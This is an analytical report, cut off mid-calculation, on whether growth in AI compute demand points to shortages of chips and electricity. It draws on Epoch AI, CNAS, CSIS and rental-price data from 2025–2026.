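# Whether growth in AI compute demand points to a shortage of power and chips

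## What AI compute demand is, and what would count as a shortage

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips installed in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers, cooling equipment and electrical gear. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide about two-thirds of this computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, so chips and electricity could run short if growth continues at that pace.

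Developers use part of their compute for training, the calculations that produce a model. They pass enormous amounts of text through a program and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on a decimal number. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 100 septillion FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and adds that experiments and abandoned models take many times more. The rest of the compute goes to inference, running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half for inference.

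Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A chatbot answers a question in a single response, while an agent works through a task in many steps, repeatedly calling itself and other software and rereading a growing set of files and earlier output. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports that a typical ChatGPT question takes about 0.3 watt-hours. It also cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of about 50 watt-hours for an agent's request with reasoning, some 170 times as much. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much compute they need.

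### From a request to a power plant

The arithmetic behind a token depends mainly on the size of the model. Each parameter that takes part in producing the token contributes one multiplication and one addition. The model also relates the token to all the text already in front of it, a step known as attention, and this part grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the sum:

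operations per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (k + v) × context length × heads × layers

Context length is the number of tokens the model takes into account. Heads are attention steps that run in parallel, and layers are attention steps that run one after another. k and v are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each step handles.

Epoch AI worked through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has 1 trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token. Each token takes 64 billion operations, not counting attention, so a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output needs a little under 600 trillion. The H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, so in theory it could finish the request in about 0.3 seconds.

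In practice, chips fall well short of the theoretical figure. Reading the input takes a lot of arithmetic, but the model writes its output one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters and stored intermediate results from memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. At those rates, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would produce about 400,000 output tokens a second.

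Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw of a GB200 at about 2,090 watts, including its share of the surrounding servers and network equipment. The rack therefore draws about 150 kilowatts, and a 1,000-token answer uses about 0.1 watt-hours. If the same model is given 128,000 tokens of input, as could easily happen in a long coding session, Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could serve 500 million output tokens a second, down from 20 billion. The energy for the same 1,000-token answer rises about fortyfold, to some 4 watt-hours.

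None of this includes cooling or losses in power distribution. Chips use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the whole site draws 2.5 watts for every watt the chips use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a rougher ratio of about two. A 1,000-watt chip therefore needs 2,000 to 2,500 watts at the site's grid connection.

Power stations must then meet that load at all times, even when some of them are down for repair. A grid spreads the reserve capacity this requires over many plants and customers, but a data centre that generates its own electricity must provide all of its own reserve. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a site running on its own gas plants needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load.

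### OpenAI's capacity as a worked example

These conversion rates all change from year to year, so compute and electricity grow at different speeds. OpenAI is the clearest case because it is the only developer of leading models to have disclosed several years of capacity figures in electrical terms. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave figures of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

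Epoch AI converts the gigawatts into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100s.

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 1,550 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 1,100 |

OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, but its electric power rose only about 9.5-fold because newer chips use less power for the same computation. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws more, but it does as much computation as 2.5 H100s, so it uses about 830 watts per H100 equivalent. A 2023 forecast with the correct figure for OpenAI's computing power two years later, but based on 2023 power use per unit of computing, would have predicted 3.4 GW for the end of 2025,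 nearly double what OpenAI reported.

The table is partly circular because Epoch AI does not know which chips OpenAI rents. It assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, so the falling wattage reflects Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the figure in the table, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, which would make growth during 2025 a bit over threefold instead of four-and-a-half-fold. Rounding also matters at the low end, since "0.2 GW" could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. These uncertainties don't change the direction of the result, but they make the figure of 17 only approximate.

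Epoch AI thinks it about 90% likely that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment, not cooling. Estimates for the whole world usually include cooling, so the two may not be directly comparable.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling, which is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. The power needed for AI chips has grown since then. Ostrovsky gives only a rough figure of "tens of gigawatts" for mid-2026, but reports that the power requirements of data centres have been doubling roughly every year.

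All data centres, including those that handle email and video, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 1.5% of the electricity the world generated. In the United States their share was 5%. Our World in Data, using IEA figures, attributes 155 TWh to data centres dedicated to AI, which is about 0.5% of the world's electricity. In the United States the share used by AI data centres is probably around 2%. These shares are slightly higher when measured against electricity consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 TWh, because some generated electricity never reaches customers. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

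A gigawatt measures the rate at which equipment draws power, and a terawatt-hour measures energy used over time. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so 30 GW would use about 263 TWh, far more than the 155 TWh on record. Both numbers can be right. The 30 GW is the capacity at the end of 2025, after a year of fast growth. If capacity doubled during the year, the average was nearer 22 GW, which would use about 190 TWh. Some of the chips sold had not yet gone into service, and those in service seldom drew their full rated power. Some AI chips are also in data centres that the IEA does not class as AI-focused.

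Terawatt-hours are the right measure for questions about fuel, emissions or AI's share of world energy use. Whether the grid can meet demand depends on gigawatts at a particular place in the most strained hour of the year. If a data centre shut down for the twenty most strained hours, its annual energy use would barely change, but the grid could do without the power plants that exist to cover those hours. Location matters as much as timing because data centres are unevenly spread. In Virginia, they use more than a quarter of the electricity. The gigawatts that developers request also differ from the gigawatts they draw because, as the IEA notes, operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

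### Shortage, scarcity, delay and the binding constraint

People in the industry use "shortage" for several situations that call for different remedies. In a strict shortage, buyers want more than is for sale at the going price, so sellers ration through queues, limits or refusals. In scarcity, the price is high but clears the market. Anyone willing to pay it can buy, and everyone else buys less or nothing. A delay is in principle milder than either, because the buyer gets what it ordered at the agreed price, but later than it wanted.

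All of these appeared in 2026. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age. That price rise is a sign of scarcity, and it is how a working market responds when demand jumps. The paper also reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity, while reserving capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. This counts as a shortage because price did not decide who got the capacity. New chip factories take two to four years to build, so delay is nearly certain whatever happens to prices. CNAS argues that the United States should not sell scarce chips to China, but the refusals and the rental prices are facts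 that others can check.

Usage limits are harder to interpret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tightened its limits during peak hours, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that developers took such limits, along with the blocking of some third-party tools, as signs of a compute crunch. They may have been, but many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra token costs them nothing, and a company that charges this way needs some cap even when it has chips to spare. Limits that tighten at peak hours are better evidence of a shortage than limits in general, though even then the company could have charged more instead.

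The binding constraint on AI compute is the input whose scarcity limits growth, so adding more of any other input would not speed it up. When power is the binding constraint, for example, extra chips sit unused. CNAS judges that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production took over in 2026. The constraint varies by company, though. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI executives said their own constraint had moved from power to chips. The constraints also affect each other. Companies that expect to wait for electricity order fewer chips, so chip makers build less, and there are too few chips when the electricity arrives.

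A testable claim of shortage therefore has to specify the good, the place, the period and the price, and a claim such as "AI will run out of power" does not specify all four.

### Why tokens served do not measure demand

Demand is the amount that buyers would take at a given price, and nobody observes it directly. Companies instead publish the number of tokens they have processed. Google recently reported 1.2 billion a second, and Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates about 5 billion a second across all providers. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year, and concludes that demand is probably growing faster than supply.

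The inference is weaker than it seems. Every token served needs a chip to produce it, so recorded use can never exceed supply. If the number of tokens served really rose tenfold while capacity at fixed model size rose 3.4-fold, then either a good deal of capacity had been idle or the average token came to require less computation, through smaller models and better software. Epoch AI's work is consistent with both explanations. It calculates that at short and medium context lengths the newest Nvidia chips could have served all the world's tokens with a trillion-parameter model, and it suggests that smaller, more efficient models made the growth possible. Price cuts also make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and some of the growth since must come from buyers responding to prices like that rather than wanting more at an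 unchanged price.

The count can also understate demand. When capacity is tight and companies impose quotas, the number of tokens served levels off, which could hide severe unmet demand. Epoch AI, which calls its measures of demand imperfect, also estimates how much the world's software engineers would use if all those who use AI daily did so as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. Its estimate is 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. This figure is not capped by recorded use, but it assumes that every employer would pay what Meta and Apple pay.

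OpenAI's accounts have the same ambiguity. Friar points out that revenue grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, in step with compute, and believes that more compute would have brought customers faster. Compute may have limited sales, or OpenAI may have bought compute as fast as sales and investors allowed. Revenue and compute would grow together in either case. Both probably happened to some extent, since Friar writes that capacity sometimes leads usage and sometimes follows it. Refused orders, waiting times and the price of an unchanged service are better evidence of unmet demand than any count of tokens.

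### The three positions

Analysts draw three broad conclusions from this evidence. Some expect demand to outrun the supply of chips and electricity. CNAS argues this for chips in 2026 and possibly for years afterwards, and Epoch AI, in its work on the compute crunch, leans toward the same view for the largest models. Others expect supply to grow because buyers can pay for it. Ostrovsky argues this for electricity, which costs so little compared with the chips it runs that a company able to afford the chips can probably afford the power too. A third group doubts the demand forecasts. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, accepts that the market has been short of capacity since 2022 but calls the present situation transitory, and attributes the crunch of early 2026 to the sudden success of one use, software development.

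## The case that demand will outrun chips and electricity

The case for a coming shortage rests mainly on the gap between two growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold. If both rates hold, demand will eventually overtake supply, however much spare capacity there is today. How soon that happens depends on current token use and capacity, and most of Epoch AI's work went into estimating those.

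### How many tokens the world's chips could serve

Epoch AI assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 was serving Kimi K2.6. Those 3.4 million chips, in 48,000 racks, provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each user had to receive at least 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

A rack's output depends heavily on how many people it serves at once. Each time the chips read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes, they can generate a token for each of several hundred users. Each extra user therefore raises the rack's output until its arithmetic units are fully busy.

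Epoch AI found that point by timing the arithmetic and the memory traffic separately. Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. At its theoretical peak speed, a GB200 rack needs about:

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can do arithmetic for some users while it moves data for others, so its speed depends on whichever task takes longer. With 100 users, moving data takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. The two times are equal at 869 users, when the rack writes about 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, adding users slows the service for everyone without increasing total output. Longer inputs lower this limit, to about 130 users at 25,000 tokens of input.

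Epoch AI then adjusted for the efficiency of real chips and for a common shortcut in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. That gave the 400,000 tokens a second per rack mentioned earlier. Across all the racks, capacity comes to 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000. The total computing speed of the world's chips is growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Epoch AI used the lower rate because the slower-growing resource sets the limit in the long run.

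The demand range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second assumes that all engineers who use AI daily use it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. It is based on a few reported figures. Some engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily.

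The supply estimate leaves out 60% of the world's AI computing power, which understates capacity, but it also assumes that no chips are busy with training, which overstates it. If other developers split their compute about evenly between training and inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, the two errors nearly cancel out. The choice of model matters more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. If buyers insist on models of that size, the same chips will serve far fewer tokens. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it does not know the size of the models behind today's token counts.

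### When demand would overtake capacity

Let S and D be today's supply and demand, and gS and gD the factors by which they grow each year. After t years supply is S × gS^t and demand is D × gD^t. They are equal when

t = ln(S/D) / ln(gD/gS)

If demand fills 30% of capacity and grows 10-fold a year while capacity grows 3.5-fold, demand will reach capacity in t = ln(3.33) / ln(2.86) = 1.15 years, or about 14 months. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows.

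| Demand as a share of capacity | Yearly demand growth | Yearly supply growth | Time until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10× | 3.5× | 14 months |
| 10% | 10× | 3.5× | 26 months |
| 60% | 10× | 3.5× | 6 months |
| 30% | 10× | 5× | 21 months |
| 30% | 7× | 3.5× | 21 months |
| 30% | 5× | 3.5× | 41 months |
| 30% | 4× | 3.5× | 9 years |

An error in the starting level of demand has a limited effect on when demand overtakes supply. Halving demand's initial share of capacity delays that date by eight months, whatever the share was. The closer the growth rates of demand and supply are, the more an error in either rate matters. Cutting demand growth from tenfold to sevenfold delays the date by only seven months, but cutting it from fivefold to fourfold delays it by more than five years. If demand grows no faster than supply, it never catches up.

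The date when demand overtakes capacity is very uncertain because the estimates span wide ranges. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and capacity at 500 million to 20 billion, so demand could be anywhere from 1% of capacity to eight times capacity. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the date falls between early 2024 and the spring of 2030.

Much of this range comes from context length, which is also the strongest part of the argument for a shortage because agents process so much input. If requests had 128,000 tokens of input, even the lowest demand estimate would reach capacity by late 2026. Epoch AI cites evidence that the average coding agent's request is much shorter, at about 25,000 tokens of input. At that length, demand would reach capacity sometime between spring 2026 and early 2029.

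### The electricity that AI labour would need

One can also estimate demand without relying on present trends, by calculating how much electricity AI would use if it did a given share of the world's work. This requires five assumptions, all of them rough.

1. An agent uses 12 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day, counting the tokens it reads as well as those it writes.
2. Those tokens sell for an average of $1.40 per million, so the day's work costs about $17.
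3. The provider spends 60% of its revenue on running the service, or about $10.
4. Electricity makes up 12% of that cost, or $1.20.
5. Electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, so $1.20 buys 20 kilowatt-hours.

One worker's output over 250 working days would take about 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The output of a billion workers would take about 5,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly 15% of the 32,000 TWh the world produces in a year and over thirty times what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. If the world added 1,000 TWh of supply a year and gave all of it to AI, reaching 5,000 TWh would take five years.

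The first two assumptions affect the estimate most. With 140 million tokens a day at $5 per million, it rises about fortyfold to 210,000 TWh, more than six times the electricity the world produces. Token counts could be higher because the programming and analysis that agents do today is easier than most work to split into parts and check. Work that depends on judgment or knowing an organisation well could take many more attempts and much more reading.

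Estimating electricity use from the chips instead of the price gives a much lower figure. On Epoch AI's figures, an agent could process 12 million tokens in about 93 requests of 129,000 tokens, each using about 4 watt-hours. Doubling the total to cover cooling and other losses gives about 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 20 in the price-based estimate. At that rate, a billion workers' output would need only about 200 TWh a year.

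The true figure probably lies between the two estimates. The benchmark-based estimate is probably too low, because the leading models are likely larger than Kimi K2.6 and few racks run as efficiently as they do in benchmarks. But treating electricity as a fixed share of the price biases the other estimate upwards. If scarce chips make tokens more expensive, estimated electricity use rises even though the chips draw no more power. A 25-fold gap between two reasonable methods makes the calculation a weak basis for forecasting a shortage, though it does show that energy per completed day's work is the quantity to watch.

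### Electricity as the tightest constraint

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with funding from OpenAI, argues that electricity is the most acute constraint on American compute. Its central measure is "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for its electricity supply. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait had reached up to seven years.

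CSIS infers from developers' behaviour that they value speed far more than cheap power. When xAI, which develops the Grok models, faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented gas generators small enough to travel by road, although they cost much more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant. CSIS also reports that hyperscalers could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same complaint in October 2025, warning of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", in a remark quoted by the venture capitalist Tunguz.

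CSIS begins its explanation of these waits with the kinds of power plant the United States has built. Installed generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. But grid operators plan around effective capacity, the part they can count on when the grid is most strained. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, counts 95% of nuclear capacity as effective, 84% of coal, 78% of gas, 34% of onshore wind and 13% of solar. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

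Flat capacity caused little trouble while demand was flat too. Now, CSIS argues, there is effectively no spare capacity nationally, and each new gigawatt of data centre demand needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region. New plants must also replace retiring ones before they can serve new customers. CSIS cites data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, on more than 80 GW of American data centre projects that could open by 2030. Running flat out all year, 80 GW would use about 700 TWh, more than a sixth of what the country consumed in 2023. (CSIS gives a figure of over 800 TWh, which 80 GW could not use even at full load.)

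This is a strong argument about timing, but it has some weaknesses. CSIS concedes that applying one grid's percentages everywhere is only a rough adjustment. Its claim that chips are a secondary concern also fits 2025 better than 2026, when chip production became the more common constraint, according to CNAS. The Memphis generators are an example of scarcity, since xAI got its power by paying more, while a seven-year queue is closer to a real shortage. CSIS also doesn't expect the problem to be permanent. It calls the engineering "not difficult" and points out that American electricity consumption grew by about 800 TWh between 1982 and 1991.

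### Rationing in the first half of 2026

Well before rental prices jumped, sellers of compute were reporting that they had run out. Tunguz's collection includes a March 2025 statement by Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, that the company was "still waving off customers or scheduling them out into the future". In February 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said he saw "no relief until 2028". Executives have a reason to say this, since unmet demand helps justify their spending to investors. But Catz described Oracle turning away customers who would pay the going price, which is rationing.

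SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 older Nvidia chips, half the providers it asked had none at all. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it has direct knowledge of the market but also a commercial interest in it.

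Its account also explains why chips can run out before prices rise much. Providers that rent chips by the hour usually keep their posted prices fixed for long periods, so when demand jumps, they run out of chips before they raise prices. Most of the market works through longer contracts, which adjust slowly because AI labs had taken large blocks of capacity for four or five years and renewed leases on older chips that other customers were waiting for.

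Prices rose partly because of demand and partly because supply that buyers had expected never arrived. Memory chips had become so expensive that manufacturers raised server prices sharply, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped projects as a result.

By April, tight supply had changed the terms of contracts as well as their price. Tunguz reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. OpenAI's Friar said the company was giving up projects "because we don't have enough compute". Anthropic's cuts to peak-hour quotas are also evidence of a shortage. Its decision to offer its newest model to only about forty organisations is poor evidence, because it was made for security as well as capacity. Anthropic also disclosed costly short-term computing contracts in its securities filing of November 2026,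 a sign of scarcity.

Rental prices rose most sharply for newer chips. The B200, the processor in Nvidia's GB200 racks, went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on an index from the data firm Ornn. Tunguz noticed that the jumps coincided with releases of new models. That fits the view that better models create demand, though a correlation over a few months can't establish it.

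### Rental prices since the summer

Rents kept climbing into the autumn and then began to fall. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news report on figures from the data firm Silicon Data, puts the November rent for a B200 without a long contract 28% above May's. Over the same period, rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that buyers expected capacity to become cheaper within a couple of years.

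Chip rental prices showed signs of easing in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which now develops Grok and rents chips to other AI companies, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's newer chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to new customers at 23% below the market price. The B200 was still about 48% above its late-August level on Ornn's index.

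SemiAnalysis' contract data point the same way. Contract rents for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), another Chinese report.

| Chip and type of price | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | almost +40% | SemiAnalysis |
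| B200, Ornn index | early March to late April 2026 | +114% | Tunguz |
| B200, spot | May to November 2026 | +28% | 钛媒体 |
| B200, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | +14% | 钛媒体 |
| B300, Ornn index | mid-October to late November 2026 | −24% | Parekh |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | October to November 2026 | −10% | 凤凰网 |

These measures cover different chips and contracts, so they can't be combined into one series. They can differ widely even for the same chip in the same week. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in recorded transactions, while providers advertised a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The direction since October is still fairly clear for the newest chips.

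SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply and denies that demand has weakened. According to 凤凰网, contracts of under three years hardly traded for most of 2026 because nearly all new capacity went into five-year deals. Then several blocks of capacity came up for rent at the same time. Nvidia's partners were bringing more than 600 MW online, SpaceX was building 3 GW, and new American export rules put about 300 MW previously rented by overseas customers back on the market. A buyer could now reserve 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

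Some evidence fits weaker demand equally well. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet rented servers. Chips that companies reserved in a panic and then did not need will have inflated demand in the spring and supply in the autumn.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, responded to the SemiAnalysis figures showing falling rents by saying that rents for large clusters with fast internal networks were still rising steeply, and that the falls were mostly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. He was also looking to rent GB300s for Grok, but only ones already switched on. Musk benefits from high rents because he rents out computing capacity himself, but his offer to rent from competitors is more convincing than his comment on prices.

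Usage limits are harder to track than rents, and token prices are only indirect evidence of them. According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November. A company turning away many paying customers would have little reason to halve its prices, so limits on paid use had probably eased by then. Quotas on flat-rate subscriptions may not have eased.

### When faster demand growth leads to rationing

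Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, thinks compute will always be scarce. In an interview that 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, he argues that each new generation of models adds useful tasks faster than the world can add chips. Even if he is right, compute may not have to be rationed, because a rising price can keep purchases equal to supply, as it does for land in a growing city.

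How far the price would have to rise depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up 1%. Write e for the elasticity, and assume that it stays constant. Once demand has caught up with capacity, the price must then multiply each year by

(gD / gS)^(1/e)

If demand at an unchanged price grows 10-fold a year and supply grows 3.5-fold, demand outgrows supply 2.9-fold a year. To balance them, the price has to rise 1.7-fold a year if e, the price elasticity of demand, is 2, 2.9-fold if e is 1, and 8.2-fold if e is 0.5. Buyers would also use 3.5 times as many tokens, so their yearly spending would rise about 6-fold, 10-fold or 29-fold, respectively.

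SemiAnalysis believed in the spring that demand was fairly inelastic, because AI tools returned perhaps five to ten times their cost and users could tolerate much higher prices. That is a good explanation for a steep rise in rents over a few months, but it can't support the trend for long. At an elasticity of 0.5, a single year's price rise would use up most or all of that return, and customers would start to drop less valuable tasks.

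Two growth rates imply rationing only if the demand figure measures what people would buy at an unchanged price and something keeps the price from rising. The tenfold figure does not clearly meet the first condition. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use grew 79% in one month, while the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. If the price elasticity of demand were about 1.2, the lower price would explain all of the extra use without any growth in underlying demand. One month is weak evidence, and the average price also falls when people switch to cheaper models. But token counts are a poor measure of gD when prices are falling this fast, and the formula for the crossing time is very sensitive to gD when it is close to gS.

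The second condition held for parts of the chip market in early 2026, where posted prices and long contracts were slow to change, but it lasted only months. Rents rose, new capacity came up for lease, and some rents fell. Grid power adjusts far less easily. State authorities in the United States control retail electricity rates, and a developer in Northern Virginia generally can't pay to skip a seven-year queue. If demand for electricity outgrows supply there, the queue gets longer, and developers who won't wait must build elsewhere or generate their own power.

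## The case that supply will expand to meet demand

Some analysts expect electricity to slow AI only briefly, because enough developers will get around the queues. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), by Anson Ho and three colleagues, gives the fullest version of this view. It argues that the United States stopped adding power because customers stopped needing more, that several sources could together supply 100 GW for AI by 2030, and that AI companies can afford them.

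### What flat electricity output shows

American electricity output has barely grown in decades, while China's has soared. Epoch AI points out that a lack of demand for more electricity could explain the flat American output, though many people conclude that the United States can no longer build. Prices help to distinguish the two explanations. A shortage would normally raise prices, but the average American price, adjusted for inflation, stayed between about 15 and 20 cents a kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024.

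Past construction is consistent with the view that power supply can expand to meet demand. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in McKenzie's podcast *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* that the United States built a lot of new generating capacity, but total output didn't rise because much of it replaced coal plants that were closing. Between 2000 and 2010, the country added a net 250 GW of gas plants, an average of 25 GW a year, according to Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*

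Flat prices are weaker evidence about the present. States control retail rates, so prices can hold steady while new customers wait years for a connection. Wholesale prices react faster. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest they rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of the rise. Construction of new transmission lines fell from about 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500 in the year Fist was speaking. Weak demand can't easily explain that decline, which Fist blames on permits and lawsuits.

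### Where 100 GW could come from

Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, but tests its argument against a higher figure of 100 GW, about 10% of the country's peak capacity. Meeting that demand would require capacity to grow by 2% to 3% a year, a rate the United States last achieved in the 1980s.

Most of the new power would come from gas and solar. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers of gas turbines, plan to raise their combined output to more than 54 GW a year by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that their plans would add up to more than 200 GW by 2030, of which grid planners would count on about 80%. If the US keeps installing solar at its 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, it would add another 200 GW in five years, though Epoch AI counts only a fifth of that as effective capacity. If data centres cut their use slightly at peak times, they could free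 up a further 76 GW on the existing grid.

GE Vernova's and Siemens' turbine plans total about 245 GW from 2026 to 2030, but that figure covers the whole world. The United States provides about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens', so if turbine deliveries are split the same way as revenue, about 70 GW would go to American customers.

| Source | Added by 2030 | Amount planners can count on |
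|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens, US share | about 70 GW | about 57 GW |
| Solar at the 2024 rate | 200 GW | 40 GW |
| Data centres cutting use at peak times | none | 76 GW |

Gas and solar together give about 97 GW, almost exactly what AI would need, but factories and homes also need new power, and old plants need replacing. Applying PJM's percentage for solar would cut solar's contribution to 26 GW. The total therefore depends heavily on flexible data centres, unless turbine makers go beyond their plans or AI companies outbid other customers. Epoch AI expects some outbidding and suggests that AI companies could buy turbine orders from other users, which would give AI more power without increasing the country's total supply.

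Other sources could add to the total. Mitsubishi, the third large turbine maker, plans to double its output over two years. Data centres in the Southwest could also run on their own solar panels, with batteries and some gas as backup. Backers of this proposal say there is room for over 1,000 GW. Epoch AI calls the idea speculative and knows of no gigawatt-scale site that plans to run mainly on solar power. It concludes that power problems will probably add "months — but not years" to construction times.

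### Electricity's small share of the cost

The rest of the argument depends on how little electricity costs compared with chips. Suppose a 1.1 GW site costs $35 billion and lasts five years, or $7 billion a year. At full power, it uses 9.6 million megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $0.6 billion, so doubling its price would raise the total yearly cost by about 8%.

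Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* allows a more careful version of this sum. It models a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, which draws 71% of its rated power on average. Cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. The yearly bill is

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $591 million

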